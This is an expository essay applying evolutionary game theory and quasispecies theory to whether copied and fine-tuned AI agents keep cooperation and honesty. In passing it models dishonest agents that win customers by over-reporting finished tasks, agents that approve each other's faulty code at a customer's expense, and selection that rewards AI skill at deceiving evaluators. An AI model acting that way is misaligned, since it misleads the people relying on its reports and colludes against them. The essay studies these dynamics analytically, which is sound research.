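# Whether fast copying and modification of AI agents erodes cooperation and shared values

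## The basic models of copying, change and cooperation

An AI agent is a program, built around a trained model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. A developer can copy the model like any other file. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training produced, can also train it further to make a variant. Evolutionary theory describes populations whose members leave copies, sometimes with changes, and its mathematics does not require the members to be alive.

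Suppose a developer builds an agent that cooperates with other agents and deals honestly with people, then runs a million copies of it. Customers fine-tune some copies, training them further on their own data. Some of these versions then write or train their successors. After many rounds of this, do the agents still cooperate and still hold the values the developer gave the original?

AI agents can already run in large numbers and modify their own code. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how OpenAI set roughly 10,000 concurrent agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and how they reached a solution in about 88 hours. It also describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations.

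### Replicators, heredity and fitness

A replicator is anything whose structure passes to its copies, such as a gene, a computer virus or an AI model's weight file. Evolution by natural selection requires variation among the members of a population, heredity (offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population) and differences in fitness, the rate at which a type leaves descendants. The biologist Richard Dawkins held that it also requires replicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* describes other accounts that require only reproduction. This dispute has some bearing on AI because an agent that designs a very different successor has reproduced without replicating.

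A mutation is a heritable difference between parent and descendant, and the mutation rate, μ, is the probability that a descendant has one. For AI agents, "modification rate" is a more natural name. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, demonstrates mutation and inheritance in a very small system. A little language model emits a 1,791-byte program that, when run, trains a new model to emit the same program. Hintze sampled 20 offspring in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. Every error in the others broke the program, so those offspring left no descendants, and Hintze therefore counts only viable offspring towards fitness. A second version of the program carried an extra 1,027 bytes of comments, which are copied but never run. In one mutant, a garbled word in the comments did no damage, and all 20 of its children inherited it. Copying a weight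 file introduces no errors, so by Hintze's reckoning a model that spreads only in that way replicates but cannot evolve.

The mathematics is the same whether fitness depends on customers choosing a product, a laboratory choosing which version to keep, or the agents themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats fitness as the amount of computing power that people allot to each program's descendants. Mutation in AI differs more from its biological counterpart than selection does. Changes to DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, while an AI that designs its successor makes large changes in a definite direction. This can produce mutation bias, where changes go one way more often than back.

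### The donation game

Biologists and economists usually study cooperation through the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) describes two players who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives the partner a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the actor, while defecting has no cost and gives nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn 0. When only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b.

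If b = 3 and c = 1, two players who cooperate get 2 each. But whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, and two players who both defect for that reason get 0. For software agents, cooperating might mean using computing time to check a partner's work.

Repeated play changes a player's incentives because the partner can respond in later rounds. The strategies that theorists study most use only the previous round. Four probabilities describe such a strategy: the chance of cooperating after both players cooperated (CC), after only the player cooperated (CD), after only the partner cooperated (DC), and after both defected (DD).

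| Strategy | CC, CD, DC, DD | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect (ALLD) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Never pays the cost |
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Pays the cost even for defectors |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Repeats the partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | 1, x, 1, x | As tit-for-tat, but forgives a defection with probability x |
| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Keeps its move after a payoff of b or b − c, changes it after 0 or −c |

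Tit-for-tat and its generous version are reciprocators, meaning they cooperate with cooperators and withhold cooperation from defectors. Win-stay lose-shift is only partly a reciprocator, because it keeps exploiting a partner that never retaliates.

The conditional strategies respond differently to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the partner retaliates in the next round, the first player then retaliates in turn, and the two alternate defections until another accident stops them. Two generous tit-for-tat players end this cycle as soon as one of them forgives a defection. Two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the round after the accident and then return to cooperating.

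But defectors can exploit tolerant strategies. A permanent defector collects x times b per round from a generous player, so generosity can survive in a long game only if that is no more than b − c. In the example, x can be at most two thirds. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates with a permanent defector every other round. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, note that it can maintain cooperation only when b is more than twice c.

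### Equilibrium and evolutionary stability

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by switching alone. Always-defect forms one with itself, and so does tit-for-tat if the game lasts long enough. With ten expected rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each, while a defector who meets tit-for-tat earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat resists defectors when the probability of another round exceeds c/b. High turnover, which replaces a large share of agents each period, lowers that probability by cutting games short.

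Nash equilibrium allows ties, and in a population ties matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the stricter definition that the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed. Write π(A, B) for the payoff of A when it plays against B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, either

π(S, S) > π(M, S),

or the two are equal and π(S, M) > π(M, M). A rare mutant must do worse against the residents, or, if it ties with them, do worse against its own kind than the residents do against it.

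Tit-for-tat fails because an always-cooperator among tit-for-tat players earns the same as everyone else, so nothing stops the number of always-cooperators from drifting upwards. García and van Veelen (2018) explain in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that once always-cooperators are common enough, defectors invade by exploiting them. With b = 3, c = 1 and ten expected rounds, defectors can invade once always-cooperators exceed about 63% of the population.

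García and van Veelen report that when agents can use any strategy for the repeated game, no strategy is evolutionarily stable, and every Nash equilibrium can be undone by some sequence of mutants. This holds however sophisticated the strategies are. They think the level of cooperation depends more on how mutation explores new strategies than on cognition. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, likewise writes that cooperation "is never fully stable" and often moves in cycles. For a population of AI agents, then, it makes more sense to ask how much of the time cooperation prevails than whether it becomes permanent. A cooperative equilibrium can then be defined more loosely as a stable state of the whole population in which most interactions are cooperative, even though some defectors are always present.

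### The replicator-mutator equation

To follow a population through time, theorists combine selection and mutation in one equation. For each type i,

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ qⱼᵢ − xᵢ φ.

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast that share changes. The fitness of type j is fⱼ, which may depend on the rest of the population. The probability that a descendant of type j belongs to type i is qⱼᵢ, so the sum counts new members of type i from parents of every type. The average fitness of the population is φ, and subtracting xᵢφ keeps the shares adding up to one. A type's share therefore rises only when it gains members faster than the population as a whole grows.

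*Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) uses the simplest version, in which a descendant keeps its parent's type with probability 1 − μ and otherwise becomes one of the other types, each equally likely. When μ = 0, only selection remains, and the formula becomes the ordinary replicator equation.

With just two types, cooperators (share x, fitness f_C) and defectors (fitness f_D), it rearranges to

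dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) + μ[(1 − x)f_D − x f_C].

The part before the plus sign is selection and the part after it is mutation. In a single-round donation game with random partners, f_C − f_D equals −c at every mix of cooperators and defectors, so selection always reduces cooperation. In the repeated game, the sign of the difference can depend on how many reciprocators there are. If everybody cooperates, selection has no effect, but mutation still produces defectors. Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, point out that all-cooperator and all-defector populations are therefore not equilibria when there is any mutation.

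Their own version has an extra term for individuals who switch strategy without reproducing. AI agents can change in both ways, since a developer may alter a copy when making it or update an agent that is already running. In the equation above, changes happen only at copying, so a type that multiplies fast produces proportionally more mutants. The equation also assumes an infinite population, which removes the effects of chance. That seems reasonable for a million agents that vary independently, but less so when the million descend from three or four base models and a single decision can remove a third of them.

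### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to divide any change in a population's average trait into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it, in slightly different notation, as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is a parent's trait value, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait value from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is a parent's fitness divided by the population average. Δz is the difference in trait value between a parent and its descendants, and E is the average over all parents. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more descendants. The remaining term measures transmission, which includes everything that happens to the trait between parent and descendant.

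Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to w, so the new average of z is E[w(z + Δz)]. Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages to one, the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z.

In a hypothetical population, 80% of the agents are honest. Honest agents have fitness 1.0 and dishonest agents 1.1, perhaps because a dishonest agent reports more finished tasks and wins more customers. Of the honest agents' descendants, 5% are dishonest, while dishonest agents never produce honest ones. Honesty is scored as 1 and dishonesty as 0, so the average score is the share of agents that are honest.

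Average fitness is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1.02. Selection alone reduces the honest share from 80% to 0.8 / 1.02, or 78.4%. Faulty transmission then removes a twentieth of that, leaving 74.5%. Selection therefore causes 1.6 percentage points of the 5.5-point fall, and faulty transmission causes 3.9. A developer who saw only the total might blame the market, even though fine-tuning caused most of the fall.

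Average fitness meanwhile rises from 1.02 to about 1.025. Any measure that tracks fitness, such as sales, would show the population improving while honesty declined.

The Price equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this explanation teaches something essential to a person who does not yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation is there to define selection and transmission. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) calls the equation "dynamically insufficient" because a forecast needs further assumptions about replication, inheritance and variation, such as those in the replicator-mutator equation. Honest agents become a minority in the sixth generation if the fitnesses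 and the 5% loss stay fixed, but the Price equation does not guarantee that they will.

### Copying speed, modification rate and selection

"Fast copying and modification" combines quantities that can vary separately. Copying speed is the number of generations per unit of time. The modification rate is the chance that a copy differs from its parent in a way it can pass on. Selection determines which copies, changed or unchanged, leave descendants. The honesty example can be rerun with different settings. Each run starts from 80%, and a generation lasts a week unless the table gives another figure.

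| Setting | Honest share after one week |
|---|---|
| As above | 74.5% |
| Two generations a week | 69.0% |
| No modification | 78.4% |
| Equal fitness for both types | 76.0% |
| Fitness reversed: honest 1.1, others 1.0 | 77.4% |
| A thousand generations a week, no modification, equal fitness | 80.0% |

Copying speed does no harm by itself, as the bottom row shows. Faster copying adds generations, which increases the total effect of modification and selection. Exact copying is also not enough to protect a trait. If there is no modification but dishonest agents still have a fitness of 1.1, the honest share falls to about 37% after twenty generations, because dishonest agents were present from the start and left more copies.

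Simulations of cooperation also separate these quantities. In the model of Tkadlec and colleagues, an agent that revises its strategy picks a new one at random with a set probability, the mutation rate. Otherwise it compares its payoff with another agent's and may imitate that agent. A separate parameter, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs affect imitation. At zero intensity, the agent imitates with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. How often agents revise their strategies is set separately. In this model a moderate mutation rate raises cooperation, so more change does not always reduce it. But at very high rates, beyond the error threshold, selection can no longer keep a favoured type in the population.

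For AI, the three are also controlled by different parties. In Harris's model, people control fitness by deciding which programs get computing power, but they do not control what successors a program designs. Even their control over fitness depends on how well they evaluate the programs. Lo and Zhao model agents that generate variants and keep the best, and prove that when the evaluation aims at the wrong target, more variants only bring the population to the wrong behaviour sooner.

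### Cooperation and human-approved values

Honesty towards people and cooperation between agents are different traits and can move in opposite directions. The donation game counts only what the two players gain and lose. Suppose two agents review each other's code for a customer. An agent that approves its partner's faulty work takes a small risk of blame and gives the partner a larger benefit. This counts as cooperation in the game, and tit-for-tat will sustain it as well as any other form of cooperation. The payoffs leave out the customer who receives the faulty code, and an agent that reports the fault counts as a defector.

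Agents may also keep every value that their developer gave them and still fail to cooperate, for instance because they rarely meet the same partner twice. The cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the original values have survived.

Harris analyses a model in which an agent's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness to people and its skill at deceiving them, and finds that evolution increases both. The people choosing agents in the model mean to reward usefulness, but they also reward deception because they cannot tell the two apart.

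## How copying errors destroy inherited information

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule must copy itself for natural selection to preserve what it encodes. He was studying the origin of life, before enzymes existed to correct copying mistakes. He found that a sequence of a given length has a maximum error rate, called the error threshold. Above that rate, the population loses the best sequence even though that sequence still reproduces faster than any other.

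### Eigen's threshold

Take a sequence of L sites, such as the bases of an RNA molecule. Copying changes each site with probability μ, independently of the others. A copy is intact only if all L sites come through unchanged, which happens with probability

Q = (1 − μ)^L.

In Eigen's model, μ is the mutation rate per site. The mutation rate in the earlier models was the chance that a copy differs from its parent at one or more sites, which is 1 − Q in Eigen's notation.

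One sequence, the favoured type, leaves α descendants for every one that any other sequence leaves. Call its share of the population x. If mutants never change back into the favoured type, the replicator-mutator equation reduces to

dx/dt = x(αQ − φ), where φ = αx + (1 − x).

The share stops changing when φ equals αQ, which gives

x = (αQ − 1) / (α − 1).

This is positive only if αQ is greater than 1. The favoured type has α descendants, of which a fraction Q are intact, and those intact descendants must outnumber the single descendant of a rival. Taking logarithms of αQ > 1 gives −L ln(1 − μ) < ln α. For small μ, −ln(1 − μ) is close to μ, so the favoured type persists only if

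μ < ln α / L, approximately.

With a fivefold advantage and 32 sites, the critical rate is 1.609 / 32, or about 0.050 per site (0.049 without the approximation). With a 10% advantage and 100 sites it is 0.0953 / 100, or about 0.001. The formula for x also gives the favoured type's share at lower rates. For α = 5 and L = 32:

| Error rate per site | Intact copies | Favoured type's share |
|---|---|---|
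| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 72% | 66% |
| 0.02 | 52% | 40% |
| 0.03 | 38% | 22% |
| 0.04 | 27% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 0% |

Biologists call the loss of the favoured type an error catastrophe, but Bull, Meyers and Lachmann point out in *Quasispecies Made Simple* (2005) that its share declines gradually and is already small when the threshold is reached.

Length matters more than advantage because the tolerable error rate depends on α only through its logarithm. A sequence twice as long tolerates half the error rate per site, and its advantage would have to be squared, for example from 5 to 25, to make up for that. The limit on length created a puzzle about early life, because a self-copying molecule without error correction could reach only perhaps 100 bases, but a molecule that encodes an error-correcting enzyme has to be much longer. One proposed solution is a group of short replicators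 that help each other copy.

Eigen's L has no obvious counterpart in an AI model, because fine-tuning can change billions of weights without affecting honesty, or remove honesty by changing only a few. The condition αQ > 1 is easier to apply if Q is the share of descendants that keep the trait, regardless of what else changes. If 5% of honest agents' descendants are dishonest, honesty persists only when honest agents are more than 1.053 times (1/0.95) as fit as dishonest ones. A trait that doesn't affect fitness has α = 1, so its threshold is zero and any steady one-way loss eventually removes it.

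### Quasispecies

At an error rate of 0.04 in the table, 91% of the population carries at least one error, so most individuals belong to a cloud of mutants around a favoured type that few have. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster named such a cloud a quasispecies. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, shows that the equations are those of the much older theory of mutation-selection balance, in which mutation keeps producing inferior types and selection keeps removing them, although some biologists had taken quasispecies theory for a rival to ordinary population genetics. Eigen's contribution was to apply the idea to long sequences at any mutation rate.

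The derivation above also shows how much the cloud of mutants lowers average fitness. At equilibrium, average fitness φ equals αQ, so copying errors multiply it by Q however harmful the mutants are. More harmful mutants each lower the average more, but they die out faster, and the two effects cancel. At an error rate of 0.04, average fitness is 1.35, compared with 5 for a population that copies perfectly.

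Choosing the best individual from a quasispecies therefore brings only a temporary gain. Bull and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fit specimen of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, and let it multiply under the same conditions as before. The fitness of its descendants fell back to the level of the original culture. Burch and Chao concluded that they had picked a rare example of the fittest type, whose offspring had then mutated into the usual mix of variants. A developer who picks the best-behaved of many forks, and then lets customers modify it as heavily as before, should expect a similar decline.

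### Muller's ratchet

Eigen's calculation assumes an unlimited population. In a finite one, chance can remove the favoured type at error rates well below the threshold.

Suppose each copy acquires U harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces fitness by a fraction s. In a very large population, the share of individuals with no harmful mutations settles at e^(−U/s). If U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, that share is 0.67%, or about 6,700 individuals in a population of a million but only seven in a population of a thousand. A few unlucky generations can eliminate all seven. If mutations never reverse, the loss is permanent. The best remaining individuals then have one harmful mutation each, and in time chance eliminates them too. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

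The ratchet turns faster when mutations are only slightly harmful, because selection removes their carriers so slowly that they come to make up nearly the whole population. If s is 0.01 instead of 0.02, the number of undamaged individuals in a population of a million falls from 6,700 to 45.

Wilke stresses that the ratchet and the error threshold are different processes. The ratchet disappears as the population becomes infinite, but the threshold remains, and its position depends only weakly on population size. Bull and colleagues add that a finite population behaves much like an infinite one when its size multiplied by the mutation rate is far above one. When that product is far below one, nearly every individual belongs to a single type, and the population doesn't form a cloud of mutants. The smaller the population, the more chance influences which type that is.

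Even when a million agents belong to only a few separately modified lineages, a developer can stop the ratchet (the buildup of harmful copying errors) by going back to a stored, exact copy of the original model, which a virus cannot do.

### Survival of the flattest

In Eigen's model all the rivals are equally fit, and a mutant of a rival is just another rival. Bull and colleagues consider a more general case, in which the favoured type has fitness w₁ and loses a fraction μ₁ of its offspring to mutation, while a less fit type has fitness w₂ and loses μ₂. They call w(1 − μ) a type's replacement rate. The favoured type persists only while

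w₁(1 − μ₁) > w₂(1 − μ₂).

A slower reproducer can outcompete a faster one if mutation harms it less. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. The name comes from the fitness landscape, a picture in which position represents a genotype (an individual's full set of inherited information) and height represents its fitness. Mutated offspring of a type on a narrow peak land on the low ground around it, while those of a type on a broad plateau mostly land on the plateau.

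Harris gives a formula for this, as background to his model of AI lineages. Genotypes are points in a space of d dimensions, a peak is a bell curve with height f_max and width s, and mutation moves each descendant a random distance of typical size σ. With ν = σ²/s², a population on the peak grows by the factor

λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

per generation. In two dimensions the exponent is 1. A narrow peak of height 2 with ν = 1 has a growth factor of 2 × 0.382 = 0.76. A broad peak of height 1 with ν = 0.01 has a growth factor of 0.90, and it wins although its best genotype is only half as fit.

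These values of ν make the broad peak ten times as wide as the narrow one. If mutations become ten times smaller, the growth factors are 1.81 for the narrow peak and 0.99 for the broad one, so the narrow peak has the advantage. The two growth factors are equal when the size of a typical mutation is about four fifths of the narrow peak's width. Adding dimensions greatly reduces a narrow peak's growth factor. With the original mutation size and 20 dimensions instead of two, the broad peak's growth factor is 0.37 and the narrow peak's is about 0.0001.

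In this formula, σ is the size of changes, not how often they happen. An AI model may go through a few large modifications or many small ones. Harris applies the formula only to biology, since it assumes no mutation bias.

Flat regions exist partly because many genotypes produce the same trait. Bull and colleagues show that a trait's replacement rate rises with the number of connected genotypes that produce it, since more mutations then leave the trait unchanged. They also model a 40-site sequence whose fitness falls in steps as mutations accumulate, with plateaus at 1 to 4, 5 to 14 and 15 to 31 mutations. At low error rates the perfect sequence persists. As the rate rises, the population moves to the plateau of 5 to 14 mutations and then to that of 15 to 31. It never settles on the plateau of 1 to 4, which is too narrow for the fitness it offers. A small rise in the error rate can therefore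 move a population from the perfect sequence directly to much worse ones.

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001) tested survival of the flattest with programs that copy themselves inside a computer, make random errors and compete for processing time. They started two populations from each of 40 ancestral programs, in environments that were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population ended up replicating more than 1.5 times as fast as its high-mutation counterpart.

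The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower program won once the mutation rate was high enough. The slower programs had evolved under heavy mutation and tolerated it better. Because the researchers chose pairs with a large difference in speed, the result confirms that robustness can outweigh speed, but not that it usually does. Wilke's review describes later work by Comas and colleagues, also on digital organisms, in which population size had little effect on the mutation rate at which the flatter type took over. The flatter type still won consistently in populations of only 250.

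If this carries over to AI, the values that last through heavy modification will be those that most modifications don't change. These won't necessarily be the values that make an agent perform best or that its developer cares about most.

### Losing information without dying out

An error catastrophe replaces one type with another, and the population can survive it. Bull and colleagues illustrate this with a favoured type of fitness 3 and a rival of fitness 2. Mutants of the favoured type become rivals, and mutants of the rival die. If the favoured type mutates at rate 2m and the rival at rate m, their replacement rates are 3(1 − 2m) and 2(1 − m), respectively. These are equal at m = 0.25, where each parent still leaves 1.5 offspring of its own type. Above that rate the favoured type disappears, but the rivals keep increasing until m reaches 0.5.

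If there were no inferior type and all mutants of the favoured type died, the population would go extinct at m = 1/3. The inferior type therefore keeps the population alive at error rates that the favoured type could not survive.

Halving both fitnesses, to 1.5 and 1, leaves the error threshold at 0.25 because the threshold depends only on their ratio. But the favoured type then fails to replace itself once the mutation rate m exceeds 1/6, and the rival does so at any rate above zero. As m rises, the whole population therefore dies out before m reaches the error threshold.

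Most quasispecies models cannot represent extinction, because they hold population size constant and track only the share of each type. Wilke calls this soft selection. Under hard selection, the population shrinks when average fitness is too low. AI agents are currently closer to soft selection, since demand and computing power largely determine how many run. The number of agents could therefore keep rising long after none of them have the original values.

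### Forcing viruses to mutate

RNA viruses mutate so often that they seemed a natural place to look for the error threshold. Many make about one error per genome each time they copy themselves. If their error rate is already close to the threshold, a drug that raises it might push them over.

In *RNA virus error catastrophe* (2001), Crotty, Cameron and Andino tested how copying errors affect poliovirus. They grew the virus in cells treated with ribavirin, an antiviral drug that resembles an RNA building block and causes copying errors when the virus incorporates it. They then counted the mutations and measured the viral genomes' infectivity, or how well they could start new infections. A dose that raised mutation 9.7-fold reduced infectivity by 99.3% in a single round of infection. The article *Pushing viruses over the error threshold* on virology.ws puts infectivity at about 30% when genomes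 have an average of two mutations, and almost zero when they have seven.

Polioviruses that resist ribavirin provide further evidence that copying errors cause the damage. According to the same article, changing one amino acid in the enzyme that copies the viral RNA makes poliovirus resistant to the drug, and the changed enzyme makes fewer mistakes than the normal one. So selection can lower the mutation rate when mutation becomes too harmful.

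Researchers have also used mutation-causing drugs to wipe out laboratory populations of foot-and-mouth disease virus and of lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which infects mice, according to *Arenaviruses and Lethal Mutagenesis. Prospects for New Ribavirin-based Interventions*. Extinction was more likely when the population was small or its fitness already low. In the computer model described in *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold*, HIV-1's error threshold was two to six times its natural mutation rate.

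These experiments show that too many errors can destroy a virus population, but they are much weaker evidence for Eigen's threshold. Poliovirus lost infectivity because ribavirin damaged its genomes beyond use, and the experiment did not show a robust but slower type taking over from a faster one. Bull and colleagues classify the death of a virus population under such drugs as an extinction, and in 2005 they wrote that no experiment had yet demonstrated an error threshold. Ribavirin is also awkward to use in these experiments because it has several other effects. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* mentions effects on the patient's immune response and on the supply of RNA building blocks, and describes how the drug works as still largely unresolved.

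### The dispute over lethal mutants

In Eigen's model, all the competing variants reproduce, but real mutants often do not. Researchers have disputed for decades whether an error threshold still exists when some mutants do not reproduce.

In 1993 Wagner and Krall proved that, in their model, an error threshold exists only if no mutant is lethal. Wilke took this to be true of evolution generally and concluded that viruses, which have many lethal mutants, cannot have an error threshold. He argues that at high error rates in Eigen's model, mutants displace the favoured type by sheer numbers. Dead mutants cannot displace it, so in an infinite population of constant size a few individuals of the favoured type always remain.

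Summers and Litwin (2006) made the related objection that the threshold in Eigen's own model depends on defective genomes continuing to replicate at a substantial rate. *Replicative Homeostasis III*, which argues for a rival theory of how viruses respond to drugs, takes up their criticism and cites evidence that about 40% of random single mutations kill an RNA virus and another 30% harm it without killing it.

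A small change to the derivation of the threshold shows how much lethality matters. Suppose that only a fraction κ of mutants can live, whichever type they come from. A rival now leaves Q intact copies and κ(1 − Q) living mutants, so the favoured type persists if αQ > Q + κ(1 − Q), or

Q > κ / (α − 1 + κ).

When κ = 1, this is Eigen's condition. For a favoured type with a 10% advantage, the highest tolerable share of faulty copies is:

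| Lethal mutants | Highest tolerable share of faulty copies |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 95% | 67% |
| All | No threshold |

Here lethal mutants raise the threshold, because they reduce competition from rivals, but they abolish it only if no mutant survives at all.

Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, reached the same conclusion with a more realistic landscape. They used sequences of 50 sites, each 0 or 1, in which every wrong site reduced fitness by 1%. With no lethal mutants, the population drifted smoothly away from the best sequence as the error rate rose. A sharp threshold appeared when 95% of mutants were lethal.

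They trace the disagreement to the structure of Wagner and Krall's model, which arranges genotypes in a single chain and lets each mutate only to its neighbour. A real sequence can change at several sites at once. When a sequence with one wrong site is copied, mutations can correct that site and damage another, leaving the copy as fit as the original. The best sequence has no equally fit sequence to mutate into, so every mutation makes its descendants less fit, and mutation harms it more than its rivals.

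Takeuchi and Hogeweg also traced ancestry. They found that nearly all individuals in the distant future descend from sequences close to the best one when error rates are low, and from sequences close to random when error rates are high. In a simulation of about 100,000 individuals with 95% lethality, the threshold was lower than in an infinite population. At an error rate of 0.025 per site, just above this lower threshold, the common ancestors switched at random between near-best and near-random sequences.

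In a reply printed with the paper, Wilke accepted the counterexample and agreed that Wagner and Krall's proof does not extend beyond their chain. He maintained that whether and where a threshold exists depends on the landscape, and that crossing it is different from extinction. Takeuchi and Hogeweg's results support his point about the landscape, since their model had no sharp threshold until they added lethal mutants. But both with and without those mutants, the population lost the best sequence at error rates far below those of random copying.

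*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its simplified model, the error catastrophe begins exactly where the mutants' selective disadvantage falls to zero, so crossing the threshold is much like ordinary selection for a more robust competitor. On this account, the outcome depends on whether viable competitors lose less to mutation than the favoured type does, and lethal mutants matter only because they change that comparison.

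Broken forks of AI agents are therefore fairly harmless to the original values. A fork that crashes or produces nonsense loses its users and leaves no descendants. The forks that can displace the original still work well and have lost only the trait in question.

Quasispecies models also treat mutation only as damage, as Bull and colleagues acknowledge, and leave out its role in finding better types. But people usually modify AI models to improve them. When a fork becomes more useful but loses some of the original's values, the original's advantage α shrinks, and so does the highest modification rate at which the original can persist.

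Wilke notes that the theory's conclusions do not apply when a type's fitness depends on how common the other types are. The fitness of reciprocators does depend on this, so they have no fixed α to put into Eigen's formula.

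## When mutation removes the cooperative equilibrium

A reciprocator's advantage over a defector depends on how many other reciprocators it meets. When mutation turns some reciprocators into defectors, selection favours the remaining reciprocators less strongly. This feedback can make cooperation collapse suddenly, whereas the favoured type in Eigen's model declines gradually.

### A critical rate for one-way changes

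Take a large population in which every agent plays either tit-for-tat or always-defect. Agents meet at random, and each pair plays n rounds of the donation game on average. Two reciprocators earn n(b − c) each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a reciprocator meets a defector, it loses c in the first round and the defector gains b. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population, they earn xn(b − c) − (1 − x)c on average and defectors earn xb. The gap between them is

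Ax − c, where A = (b − c)(n − 1).

So reciprocators become more common only when their share exceeds c/A. With b = 3, c = 1 and ten expected rounds, A is 18 and the required share is 1/18, or about 5.6%.

Now suppose that in each generation a fraction μ of reciprocators turn into defectors, and no defectors turn back. Every agent has a baseline fitness of 1, and each unit of payoff adds s, the strength of selection. The replicator-mutator equation then becomes

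dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(Ax − c) − μx.

The share stops changing at x = 0, or where

s(1 − x)(Ax − c) = μ.

The left side, plotted against x, is a hump that rises from zero at x = c/A, peaks at a height of s(A − c)²/(4A) at x = (A + c)/(2A), and returns to zero at x = 1. If μ is below the peak height, the equation has two solutions. The larger is a stable cooperative equilibrium, while the smaller is unstable and marks the edge of the cooperative basin, the range of starting shares from which the population ends up cooperative. As μ rises, the two solutions approach each other, merge at the peak and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation.

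With s = 0.01, a reciprocator among reciprocators has a fitness of 1.20, and a lone defector among them has 1.03. The critical rate is 0.01 × 17²/72, or about 0.040.

| Modification rate | Stable share of reciprocators | Minimum share for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.6% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 86% | 19% |
| 0.03 | 77% | 29% |
| 0.04 | 56% | 50% |
| 0.041 | 0% | No recovery |

The lowest stable nonzero share of reciprocators is about 53%, and just above the critical mutation rate the only equilibrium is zero. If reciprocators kept their full advantage of 0.17 however few they were, they could survive any mutation rate up to 0.17. Because their advantage shrinks as they become rarer, the highest rate they can survive is about three quarters lower.

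The critical rate also depends on how long games last. It falls to 0.015 if games have five expected rounds instead of ten, and to about 0.001 if they have two. It depends less on when changes happen. If agents change only when they are copied, the critical rate is about 0.037, because reciprocators multiply faster.

If modification and selection both happen once per generation, copying speed affects only how soon any collapse happens, because it doesn't appear in the formula. If developers instead update running agents on a fixed schedule, faster copying allows more selection between updates. This helps reciprocators unless the higher turnover shortens their games too much.

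### Why lowering the rate does not restore cooperation

Suppose the modification rate rises to 0.041, reciprocators die out, and the developer then cuts the rate to 0.03. A population with 77% reciprocators would be stable at that rate, but this one has none, and one-way changes never create any. The developer would have to add enough reciprocators to make up 29% of the population. Even if modification stopped completely, reciprocators would have to make up at least 5.6%.

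A brief burst of modification can have the same effect. If the usual modification rate is 0.02, reciprocators make up 86% of the population. If the rate rises to 0.10 for 25 generations, their share drops below 19%, the level below which it can't recover, and keeps falling to zero even after the rate returns to 0.02.

At a constant mutation rate of 0.041, reciprocators take about 460 generations to fall from 90% of the population to 10%. They spend almost 300 of those generations between 63% and 43%, which an observer could easily mistake for a stable mixture. Cutting the rate to 0.03 during that period would still save cooperation, because reciprocators' share is above 29%.

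### Changes in both directions

If defectors turn into reciprocators as often as the reverse, the equation becomes

dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(Ax − c) + μ(1 − 2x).

*Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same mutation term. Mutation raises the share of reciprocators when they are a minority, lowers it when they are a majority, and has no effect at exactly one half. The effect of selection at one half therefore determines which equilibrium survives.

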